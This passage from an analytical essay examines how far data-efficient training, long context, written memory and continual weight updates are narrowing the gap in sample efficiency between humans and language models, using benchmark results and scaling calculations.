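Sutskever treats people as proof that a much better way of learning exists. The easiest part of that claim to measure is how much more data models need than people do. If present methods are already closing that gap, premise 2 is weaker than it looks.

### Counting words

BabyLM, an annual competition to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters, assumes that this is 100 million words by age 13. The true number may be lower. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay arguing that the gap is mostly an illusion, recordings of young children suggest tens of millions of words by age 12.

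The same essay gives the training data of Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, and

27,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 270,000.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens from birth to adulthood, while the leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls the difference "close to a million fold". Another essay puts the gap at about four orders of magnitude, but its own figures give more than five. A person who read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need about 600,000 years to read a training set of 26 trillion words.

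These ratios show how much text developers used, which may be far more than the models needed. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that training a model to a given quality with the least compute takes about 20 tokens per weight, but that developers now use up to 2,000. A small model trained on extra text costs less to run than a large one, so part of the gap comes from a business decision. Models also know far more facts than any 13-year-old, so a fairer comparison would measure how much text a model needs to match only a child's command of language.

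### What children get besides words

Children also see, hear and touch things. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that the eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits in the first 12 years, or 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. Counted this way, the child has had more data than the model. But what a child sees is nearly identical from one moment to the next, and nobody knows how much of it the child learns from. Patel's estimate for all the senses is only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would mean the model has still had far more data.

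Vision makes up nearly all of the brain's sensory input, so if it explained the gap, people born blind should learn much more slowly. Byrnes points out in a comment on the essay that they are about as capable as anyone else, except where sight matters. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes a similar point about deaf and blind people, whose reasoning on unfamiliar problems is often normal. This is good evidence that people's efficiency doesn't come from the quantity of sensory data they receive. It doesn't rule out that some experience of objects is necessary, since blind children still handle things and move around.

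Evolution is the other usual explanation for the gap, and Amodei relies on it. Patel replies that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so evolution cannot have stored anything like a trained network. It could have found good settings and goals for learning, which take much less space. Evolution would then have supplied a better learning method rather than the missing data.

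Prior knowledge, whatever its source, makes a large difference to how quickly people learn a new task. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple platform game, then disguised its objects so that ladders no longer looked like ladders and monsters no longer looked dangerous. Completion time rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Removing most of these cues had little effect on a learning program that had never used them. Much of people's apparent speed at new tasks therefore comes from what they learned earlier, so comparing them with an untrained network exaggerates the gap.

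Byrnes accepts this about learning to drive, where 30 hours of lessons follow some 17 years of other experience. But he says no existing algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though nobody has tried this.

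### Whether bigger models would close the gap

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is larger than any current model if one connection between neurons counts as one weight. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* puts the brain at about 150 trillion connections and cites a rumoured 10 trillion weights for Claude Mythos. The brain's size could therefore explain some of its efficiency.

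The Chinchilla scaling law allows a rough estimate of how much. It gives a model's prediction error, or loss, as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the error that no model could remove. The second term is the cost of having too small a model and the third is the cost of having too little data. When a developer divides a fixed computing budget between the two in the best way, α*A*/*N*^α equals β*B*/*D*^β. Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. The second term vanishes, and the third can grow to take its place, so the model reaches the same loss with less data. The saving is a factor of

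(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With Chinchilla's published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this comes to about 8.5. Patel rounds it to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. The calculation shows that model size alone cannot make up a factor of 270,000. But the law describes one way of training, which uses each piece of text once, and a better procedure could have a different curve.

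### How little a pass-or-fail reward reveals

RL has a separate problem with efficiency. When an attempt ends in a pass or a fail, the most that the reward can teach on average depends on the chance of success, *p*:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A model that always fails gets no information from another failure.

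| Chance of success | Average information per attempt | Information in a success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 10 bits |

In pre-training, by contrast, the model learns from every token. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, compares pre-training with reinforcement learning (RL) in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Identifying one token from a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits, or about 11 for a learner that already knows how common each token is. At 11 bits each, 10,000 tokens of new text could supply up to 110,000 bits, while a 10,000-token attempt at a mathematics problem in RL supplies at most one.

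In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published scores for its reasoning models and found that RL training needed about 10,000 times more computing power to match the gain from letting a model think 100 times longer on each question. He argues that RL produced large gains at first only because companies had spent so little on it, and that such increases in computing power would soon be impractical. A forum version, *How well does RL scale*, extends the estimate to the jumps between early GPT models, each of which took about 100 times more pre-training. Matching one of those jumps would take about 1,000 times more computing power through longer thinking and, because RL seems to need twice as many powers of ten, about a million times more through RL.

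Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data on RL scaling is thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Benchmark scores have also kept rising since Ord wrote, although better data and longer thinking may have contributed as much as RL.

Patel has made the same argument about bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that its author labels speculative, replies to both of them. RL often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect success within a few thousand training steps, and strong gains can appear within ten, which should hardly be possible if bits were all that mattered. Each step uses many attempts, but the total is tiny compared with pre-training. The post proposes that RL's few bits all concern success, while most of the bits in ordinary text concern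 details such as which of two synonyms the writer chose. As evidence, it notes that training a model to predict every token of its own successful attempts supplies more bits but works less well than RL.

The same explanation implies a limit on what RL can do. The author agrees with Patel that a model must already succeed fairly often before RL can help, and says that RL cannot teach anything as large as a language from scratch. Developers therefore train models on examples of the desired behaviour before using RL. This suggests that RL can make a good research habit more reliable if the model already shows it occasionally, but will struggle to teach one that almost never appears in the model's attempts.

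The one-bit limit applies only to pass-or-fail rewards. A grader that marked 50 steps could supply up to 50 bits per attempt. Developers can also get more information from pass-or-fail rewards by choosing tasks that the model gets right about half the time. But denser feedback has proved hard to use. According to the blog post, value functions and the reuse of old attempts, both standard in earlier RL, have worked less well for language models than a simple reward at the end of each attempt.

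AI systems have done much better in games. EfficientZero V2, a system that plans using its own learned model of a game, played 26 Atari games for about two hours each. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that its median score was 1.29 times the human level. It beat people at 15 of the games but failed badly at some that require long exploration, scoring 100 in Private Eye against about 70,000 for people. Byrnes objects to calling such systems efficient, because they replace real practice with a great deal of simulated practice. His objection matters for a comparison with the brain, but it matters less to a company that has plenty of computers and few chances to practise the real task.

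### Experiments with a fixed amount of text

BabyLM comes close to the fairer test because it fixes the amount of text and measures what a model learns from it. In the smaller of its two English tracks in 2026, entrants could use up to 10 million words of text, a few years' worth for a young child, and repeat it for up to 100 million words of training in total. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the leading score in early September, an average of 42.25 across nine measures. The best entry from another team scored 41.80.

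The separate measures are more informative than the average. Yang and colleagues compared ten leading entries. The models picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 67% to 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On everyday physical questions, such as how to use an object, they scored between 36 and 41, where guessing would give 37.5. They also did poorly at tracking an object after someone moves it, scoring between 17 and 29. Current methods can thus learn a fair amount of grammar from about as many words as a small child hears, but very little about the situations those words describe. Children learn about objects mostly by handling them, so a text-only test puts the models at a disadvantage here.

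Kim and colleagues instead asked how good a model a developer could train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. They trained their models on 200 million tokens of web text. The usual approach is to repeat the text and enlarge the model, but both eventually made predictions on new text worse because the models began to memorise the training text. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

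Two old techniques helped a lot. The first, weight decay, discourages memorisation by pulling every weight slightly towards zero during training. The best setting was about 30 times stronger than usual, and with it larger models kept improving. The second was to train several models separately on the same text and average their predictions, which works because each model learns somewhat different patterns.

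To convert the improvement into data, the team worked out how much text the usual approach would need to reach the same loss. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a follow-up study, gives the relevant curve. With unlimited computing power, the usual approach should reach a loss of

1.30/*D*^0.23 + 1.89,

where *D* is in billions of tokens. Kim and colleagues estimate that their combined method would approach a loss of 3.17. Setting the formula equal to 3.17 gives a *D* of about 1.07 billion, a little over five times the 200 million tokens they used. Their own figure is 5.17.

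That figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. The best combination the researchers trained, five models of 1.4 billion weights each, was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the usual approach. A single small model trained on text generated by a group of eight models kept 83% of the group's advantage.

In another test, the team continued training an existing model on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens by an earlier recipe averaged 39.2%. However, the model had already been through ordinary pre-training, and some of the improvement came from better settings than the earlier recipe used.

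The largest recent claim of a gain in sample efficiency comes from Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an open contest to learn as much as possible from 100 million tokens. That is about 75 million words, close to the number a child hears. In March 2026, Q Labs announced a tenfold gain, saying that a group of models with 18 billion weights in total had learned as much from the 100 million tokens as a standard model would from a billion.

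Other methods create new training material. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes one called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, in which a model learns how related documents differ and then writes new variations on the originals. In tests with up to a trillion tokens, this method achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have brought. Another method trains a model on patterns from simple artificial worlds before training it on any language. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) says that earlier studies of this second method had not explicitly compared its value when text is scarce with its value when text is plentiful.

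These gains are small compared with the gap. Multiplying the tenfold improvement by the 8.5-fold saving from unlimited size gives only an 85-fold gain, and even that probably counts some of the same improvement twice. The gains are also uncertain at larger scales, because Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and Qwen 3 used more than 20,000 times as many. Kim and colleagues predict from their curves that the fivefold advantage will persist, but they describe the curves as noisy.

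### Saving data and saving computing power

The usual estimates of algorithmic progress, such as the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, measure compute efficiency, which is how much less computing power a new method needs to reach the same result. They do not show whether the gap in sample efficiency is closing. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) expresses compute efficiency as a multiplier, where 2 means half the computing power. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) defines the corresponding measure for data as the number of examples a reference method would need to match the new method, divided by the number the new method used.

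The two can move in opposite directions. Chinchilla scaling made training cheaper partly by telling developers to use smaller models and more text, so it counts as progress in computing power while using more data. The Slowrun result goes the other way. Under the Chinchilla rule, a billion tokens would suit a model of about 50 million weights. Training cost is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so even one pass through 100 million tokens with 18 billion weights costs

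(18 billion × 0.1 billion) / (0.05 billion × 1 billion) = 36

times as much. Such methods usually make many passes, which multiplies the cost again.

Developers had little reason to make this trade while text was abundant. Patel wrote in June 2026 that it wasn't clear the field had made much progress in sample efficiency over the last few years, as opposed to collecting better and more varied data. The incentive is changing. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while the computing power companies use for pre-training grows fourfold. The slow progress so far may partly reflect a lack of effort, so it is weak evidence that present methods cannot do better.

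### How much the gap matters for AI research

The reader who replied to Patel's dilemma pointed out that an inefficient learner can still be very useful if many copies practise in parallel and share what they learn. Patel makes a similar point about office work, where a company can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions and still profit.

Running more copies of an AI system doesn't help it learn faster from a company's largest training runs, because every copy has to wait for the same runs to finish. If the company completes four of these runs a year, a learner that needs 1,000 examples would need 250 years. Past runs aren't a ready source of examples either, because companies keep most details of their largest runs secret.

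That calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts each training run as a single data point. A run produces thousands of measurements that an agent can read and reason about without any change to its weights. Researchers also predict the results of large runs from series of small ones, as Kim and colleagues did. The gap in sample efficiency therefore matters most for judgements that small experiments can't inform, such as whether a new architecture will keep its advantage at a thousand times the size.

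AI agents can try many ideas for improving sample efficiency, because a BabyLM entry trains on only 10 million words and is scored by a computer. Yang and colleagues say that their AI system, Qiushi Engine, autonomously carried out the research behind their leading entry, from reading the literature to analysing the results. This is the team's account of its own system, and the entry led by less than half a point. But it does show that an AI system that learns inefficiently can work on parts of the search for more efficient learning.

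The clearest sign that present methods were closing the gap would be an ordinary transformer, trained by next-token prediction and RL, that matched a current frontier model on new tasks after learning from a hundredth as much text and practice. It could not learn from a larger model's answers, because it would then benefit indirectly from that model's training data. The efficiency gain would also have to grow as researchers moved from millions of tokens to trillions. A constant fivefold or tenfold gain would make data last longer but still leave people thousands of times more efficient than models.

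## How far context and written memory can stand in for learning

A model may need thousands of examples to learn something in its weights but only one paragraph to use the same information in its context window. Developers can therefore try to help agents improve on the job without further training, by saving what an agent finds out in a form it can read later. Amodei expects this to work well, perhaps well enough for AI to automate research with frozen weights.

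### Ways to remember with frozen weights

Suppose an agent spends a week running small training experiments. On Monday it finds that runs on one group of machines crash unless it halves the batch size, the number of examples the network processes at each step. The agent could still use this finding on Friday in several ways.

The simplest method is to leave everything in the context window, where Monday's crash and its solution remain word for word. When the window fills up, the agent's software can replace older material with a shorter summary, a step developers call compaction. But the agent then has to predict which details it will need later. Patel lost an optimization in Claude Code because of a wrong prediction of this kind.

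The agent can also write to a file. A note file might contain one line about the crash. A skill file contains instructions for one type of task, such as launching a training run, and the agent opens it whenever that task comes up. Retrieval systems keep past sessions in full, so nobody has to decide in advance what matters, and search them for passages similar to the current problem. The search can miss Monday's session, though, if Friday's fault has the same cause but different symptoms.

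Cartridges, a method that Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2025, store documents as numbers instead of words. When a transformer reads a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. For later tokens, the model uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and then draws on those tokens' values. A Cartridge replaces a document's keys and values with a much smaller artificial set. To make one, the model generates conversations about the document, and a training procedure adjusts the artificial keys and values until the model's predictions with the Cartridge roughly match its predictions with the full document. The model's weights stay the same, but every Cartridge needs its own small training run.

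### The memory needed for six months of reading

With ordinary context, the model has to store a key and a value in every layer for every token. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through

250 × 60 × 8 × 130 = 15.6 million words

in 130 working days, or about six months. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 21 million tokens.

Take a model with 80 layers. Each layer stores keys and values for 8 attention heads, which are parts of the layer that look for different relationships between tokens. Each key or value has 128 numbers per head, and each number takes up 2 bytes. One token then needs

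2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or about 0.33 MB, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. Six months of reading needs about 7 TB. That would fill 24 GPUs with 288 GB of memory each, and the chips would have to read through all of it to produce each new token.

Engineers can reduce the 7 TB in several ways. Storing each number in one byte halves it. If only one layer in six attends to the whole history, and the others attend to just the last few thousand tokens, the total falls by almost another factor of six, to about 0.6 TB. The 7 TB figure already assumes that several heads share each set of keys and values, as they do in many models. With 64 separate sets instead of 8, it would have been 55 TB. Software can also move most of the data to cheaper storage and load only the parts that seem relevant. A Cartridge that compressed the text fiftyfold would reduce the 7 TB to 140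 GB. Most of these methods discard or hide some information, so they can make the model less accurate.

The estimate is high for a person, since few people read all day, but it may be too low for an agent. An agent producing 50 tokens a second without a break would write 21 million tokens in under five days. Research agents that run for months will probably have to compress their memories, however long their context windows become.

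### Finding one fact and combining many

The storage calculation mostly supports Amodei's claim that longer context is an engineering problem. A large AI company could afford 7 TB for a few valuable agents, though not for millions of users. The two difficulties Amodei described to Patel were storage and the risk that a model trained on short inputs will do worse on long ones.

Patel had pointed out that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 128,000 in GPT-4 Turbo, then stayed at roughly that size for about two years. Users also reported that models handled much longer inputs less well. He suspected that training on longer inputs would leave room for fewer of them. One example of 20 million tokens contains as much text as 2,500 examples of 8,000 tokens. Long examples must also give the model a reason to use what came much earlier. Unrelated books joined together would be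 long enough, but they would give no practice in connecting the first book with the last. Complete records of long projects would give that practice, but developers have far fewer of those than of web pages, so part of the engineering problem is a shortage of data.

How well a model uses a long input also depends on the question. To find the batch size in Monday's log, an agent has to locate one passage. To work out why five of forty runs failed, it may have to combine details from dozens of passages, none of which mentions the cause. If a model has a 99% chance of picking up each detail, independently of the others, its chance of picking up all the details for a question that depends on fifty is only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

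GraphWalks, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, measures the harder ability. It fills the context window with a long list of links between points in a network, and the model must then find, for example, all the points a certain number of steps from a starting point. On inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens, Gemini 4 Argon scored 84.2%, GPT-6 Astra 71.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.8%, according to ASCII's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か グーグル「Gemini 4 Argon」AstraやOpus 5.5超えるベンチマークも*. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads* gives their scores as 99.7%, 98.7% and 90.6%, probably on shorter inputs. If so, Astra's score is about 27 points lower on the longer inputs. The comparison comes from Google, which makes Argon.

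These scores are good evidence that context windows have become longer and more usable since Patel's complaint. But a million tokens covers only about a twentieth of the six months of reading. GraphWalks prompts also list every link explicitly and include a precise question about them, whereas a researcher often has to notice that two results are connected before anyone has asked about them.

### Continual Learning Bench

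A model could use a long input well and still fail to improve at its job. *Continual Learning Bench* measures how much an agent improves as it works through a task's problems in order. The benchmark has six tasks with 301 problems in total: fixing 19 bugs in two Python projects, answering 40 questions from an unfamiliar database, identifying radio transmitters from 90 scans, playing 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits, forecasting a furniture shop's sales 12 times, and predicting survival from an invented disease using 20 sets of patient data.

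In the database task, the column names are obscure abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. An agent that remembers such facts can answer later questions with fewer exploratory queries. After question 20, the researchers change some of the tables, so the agent must also notice which of its memories are out of date.

To separate learning from initial ability, the researchers run each system twice. In one run it keeps its memory throughout the task, and in the other it starts every problem afresh. The measure of learning is

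normalized gain = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) / (*R*ₘₐₓ − *R*₀),

where *R*₁ is the score with memory, *R*₀ is the score without it, and *R*ₘₐₓ is the highest possible score. In the database task, each correct answer earns 1 point minus the fraction of 15 permitted queries that the agent used. Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned 22.1 of 40 points with memory and 8.2 without. Its normalized gain was therefore (22.1 − 8.2)/(40 − 8.2), or 44%.

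The next table gives averages over all six tasks. "Plain context" means the system keeps its whole history in the context window for as long as it fits. With the notepad, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE updates a list of lessons after each problem.

| Memory system | Model | Normalized gain | Cost of a full run |
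|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Plain context came first, which the researchers present as a defeat for specialised memory systems, but the margins of error make the result less decisive. Claude Code's gain is statistically indistinguishable from the winner's, and Mem0 did as well as plain context when both used the same model. The results show more clearly that spending more on memory did not produce more learning, since ACE cost the most and gained little.

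A gain of 25% is also better than it sounds, because no learner could reach the maximum score. In the database task, that would require answering every question correctly without any exploratory queries, including the first question, when the agent knows nothing about the database. The benchmark has no human scores, so it doesn't measure how far agents are from human learning.

Comparing a model's results with and without memory can show when memory does harm. In the poker task, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) when it started every hand afresh, but 115 when it had a notepad. Its notes about earlier hands evidently led it to play worse than it would have with no history.

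The researchers describe two failures in detail. In the sales task, an agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. One round later, it decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over four years. Each time, the agent reacted to the latest result and neglected the longer record. In the disease task, an agent with a notepad reached the fifteenth set of data, which lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups. Earlier data contained evidence about those groups, but the agent decided that the definitions did not apply and gave all 28 the same estimates. A longer context window would not have helped, because the agent had already seen the relevant information and failed to recognise that it applied.

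The models in these tests are now several releases old. Parth Asawa, one of the benchmark's creators, also accepts that the tasks were only of medium length and may not have strained plain context enough. Asawa (2026) says in *Beyond Static Intelligence* that longer tasks are planned. Those would be a fairer test of notes and retrieval, which matter most when the history no longer fits in the context window. The first results also left out systems that change their weights, the approach Asawa finds most promising.

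### Whether agents write useful notes

An agent's notes can fail because the agent writes the wrong things or because it cannot use what it has written. SkillLearnBench's *Leaderboard & Analysis* helps to separate these explanations by comparing skill files written by people and by models. Agents completed 10.2% of the tasks correctly without a skill file and 74.5% with files written by people. With files written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, they completed 19.5% to 38.8%, depending on how the model produced the files, and with files written by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, they completed 16.7% to 34.0%.

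The best of these model-written files provided about 45% of the improvement that the human ones did. A rise from 10% to 75% is strong evidence that text alone can give a frozen model abilities it would otherwise lack, but models are worse at writing that text than at using it. Letting them improve their files using their own feedback didn't help either. Sonnet's accuracy was 31.3% with this method and 38.8% when it wrote the file in one go, and Haiku's results followed the same pattern. This fits Greenblatt's remark that models judge their own work less reliably than people do. This weakness is a particular problem for research, where an agent working on a new problem cannot rely on a manual from someone who has already solved it.

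Other agents build libraries of skill files as they work. In *ContinualSkillBench* (August 2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues still considered it unclear whether such libraries make agents better at solving tasks.

There is better evidence that agents improve over several hours on one task. In *EdgeBench* (2026), the research group ByteDance Seed let agents work on 134 realistic tasks for 12 hours each. The average score after *t* hours closely followed the curve

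*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ𝒹/*t*)^β),

where *S*ₘₐₓ is the level the curve approaches, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the time at which the agent reaches half that level, and β sets how quickly it improves. For Claude Opus 4.8, the fitted values were 0.55, 0.8 hours and 0.93. They give a score of 30% after one hour and 51% after 12. Another 12 hours would add only about two points.

Levelling off within a day would be a bad sign for an agent meant to learn for six months, but some of the remaining tasks may have been too difficult for the model even with a better memory. The early rise is not clear evidence of learning either, because an agent with more time can make more attempts even if it learns nothing from them. The fitted limits for the five models range from 34% to 63%. The highest is for GLM 5.1, whose curve had reached only about 38% after 12 hours, so that limit is too far beyond the data to be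 a reliable prediction.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the value of keeping earlier reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 places players in unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, and the score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, its paper reported that leading AI systems scored below 1%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing context.

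The standard set-up gives every company's models the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained in July that the software discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages.

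OpenAI tried keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of dropping it. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then improved from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games while producing only a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same measure. OpenAI stood to benefit from showing that its model was better than its score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra show the same effect.

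| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard set-up | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra did better with no reasoning effort and OpenAI's context management than with maximum effort and the standard set-up. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from what the software kept and how the model could use it. Astra's notes left out something important, even though it chose what to write in them. Part of the gap may arise because OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so the standard set-up puts them in an unfamiliar situation as well as taking away information.

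The gap between the set-ups does not show that Astra learned anything lasting. Both keep information only within a game, and the benchmark does not measure whether finishing one game makes the model better at the next. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

With the standard set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and the newer model, Astra, scored 62.7%, so Astra learned far more under similar limits on memory. TNW says that many reports, including its own, had instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes the effect of a better model with that of a better set-up. It is unclear from the scores whether the improvement between models came from more scale or from new training methods.

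Astra also learned quickly. With OpenAI's context management and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. So a model can need far more text in training than a person does, yet still learn an unfamiliar game from less experience.

In another test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code while it played. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others for combat and the guards' patrols. It also wrote one to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Programs like these are a form of written memory that the agent can run without having to interpret it correctly each time, as it must with notes.

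### What would settle whether context is enough

The tests so far have lasted hours or covered at most 120 related problems. A decisive test would follow agents through months of work on one research project. Later problems would depend on earlier discoveries, and the project would involve far more material than any context window can hold. The test would compare an agent that keeps its memory with an identical agent that starts each problem afresh, a person who joined the project on the same day, and a copy whose weights the developers update by training on past sessions.

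Two existing tests cover parts of this design, though neither involves months of work. Epoch AI's card-game benchmark has a model play eight times to learn and twice for a score, and compares the results with runs in which the model had no chance to learn. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* describes a test that uses fictional legal systems and invented game rules, so that a model cannot succeed by remembering its training data.

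If the agent with frozen weights improved about as much as the person did, and for as long, context and written memory would be enough for that kind of research. If it levelled off while the retrained copy kept improving, that would support Byrnes's argument that a frozen network cannot reproduce a long course of learning. Both agents might also level off well below the person. The researchers could then give the frozen agent notes written by an expert on the project. If the notes closed most of the gap, as human skill files did in SkillLearnBench, text would be adequate for storing the lessons, and the agent would lack the ability to work out which ones to write down.

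## Whether models can keep learning by changing their weights

If an agent can't write down everything it learns, developers could train the lessons into its weights instead. Learning on the job might take thousands of small updates a year, and each would have to leave the model's other abilities intact.

### How new learning damages old learning

A model with two weights can show catastrophic forgetting. It predicts bills in a café, and its weights are its estimates of the price of a coffee and the price of a cake. It first trains on orders of one coffee and one cake, which together cost $6, and settles on $3 for each. It then trains only on orders of one coffee, which cost $4. Training raises the coffee weight to 4 but leaves the cake weight at 3, because none of the new orders includes a cake. The model now predicts $7 for the original $6 order.

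The model could have handled both tasks, since prices of $4 and $2 fit all the orders. Training on the new data did not find these prices because it did not penalise mistakes on the old task. Training on a random mixture of both kinds of order would have found them, which is why replaying old examples works. However, the more a model has learned, the more old examples need to be replayed.

Forgetting also depends on how much the updates for different tasks overlap. Suppose the second task had been to predict how much more a coffee costs than a cake, which is $2. Every update would then raise the coffee weight and lower the cake weight by the same amount. The total would stay at $6, so the model would reach the right prices while still getting the original bill right. Larger networks have more room for updates that don't overlap. Two random directions in a space of *n* weights typically overlap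 by about 1/√*n*, which is 0.1 for 100 weights and 0.001 for a million. Real updates are not random, and related tasks share many weights, so this estimate exaggerates the benefit of size.

Researchers describe continual learning as a trade-off between stability, which means keeping old abilities, and plasticity, the capacity to acquire new ones. Larger weight updates usually increase both learning and forgetting. Early training can also reduce plasticity, leaving a network worse at learning later tasks.

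### Why large models forget less

Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that earlier research made forgetting look worse than it is, because it used small networks, sometimes with only a few layers, and trained them on many tasks. Pre-trained models forget less than models that start from random weights, and this advantage grows with model size. Even when a network fails at an old task, its earlier layers often still contain information about it, and retraining the output layers can recover the skill fairly easily. Standard techniques such as weight decay also reduce the loss of plasticity.

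Lampinen points out that language models also still work after several very different training stages. But developers take precautions. Many add an intermediate stage that makes the change in data less abrupt, or penalise the model during RL for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

Narrow updates can still make a model forget much of what it knew. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught a pre-trained model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. When they trained all the weights in the ordinary way, its score on a separate set of factual questions fell by 89%. The model had only 1.3 billion weights, so a much larger one might have lost less.

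### A model that teaches itself

Fine-tuning a model on an expert's answer makes it copy everything about the answer, including wording the model would never have chosen. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this by training the model on its own answers.

The same model plays two roles. Suppose a user asks for a weather forecast, and the model has to call the right software tool. As the student, the model sees only the request and writes an answer. As the teacher, it also sees an expert's example, and it computes how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. If the student gave the correct tool a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 90%, training raises the student's probability. Where the two agree, almost nothing changes. With *x* for the request, *c* for the example and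 *y* for an answer that the student writes, training lowers the average of

log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*).

This works only if the example helps. On a test of tool use, the model chose correctly 42% of the time without an example and 100% of the time with one.

The team then trained a model with 7 billion weights on three skills, one after another: tool use, chemistry questions and medical questions. The model learned each skill and kept the others when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning it got worse at each skill once training moved on to the next.

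Another experiment taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international aid in 2025.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| More pre-training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
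| Unchanged model with the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

The indirect questions matter most because they test whether the model can use a fact in a way it has not practised. A different way of training on the same material closed most of the gap, whereas Sutskever attributes poor generalization to a missing principle of learning. But an unchanged model did at least as well when it had the right article to read (last row). For plain facts, a good system for storing and retrieving documents may therefore be enough, and the case for changing weights depends more on skills that are hard to write down.

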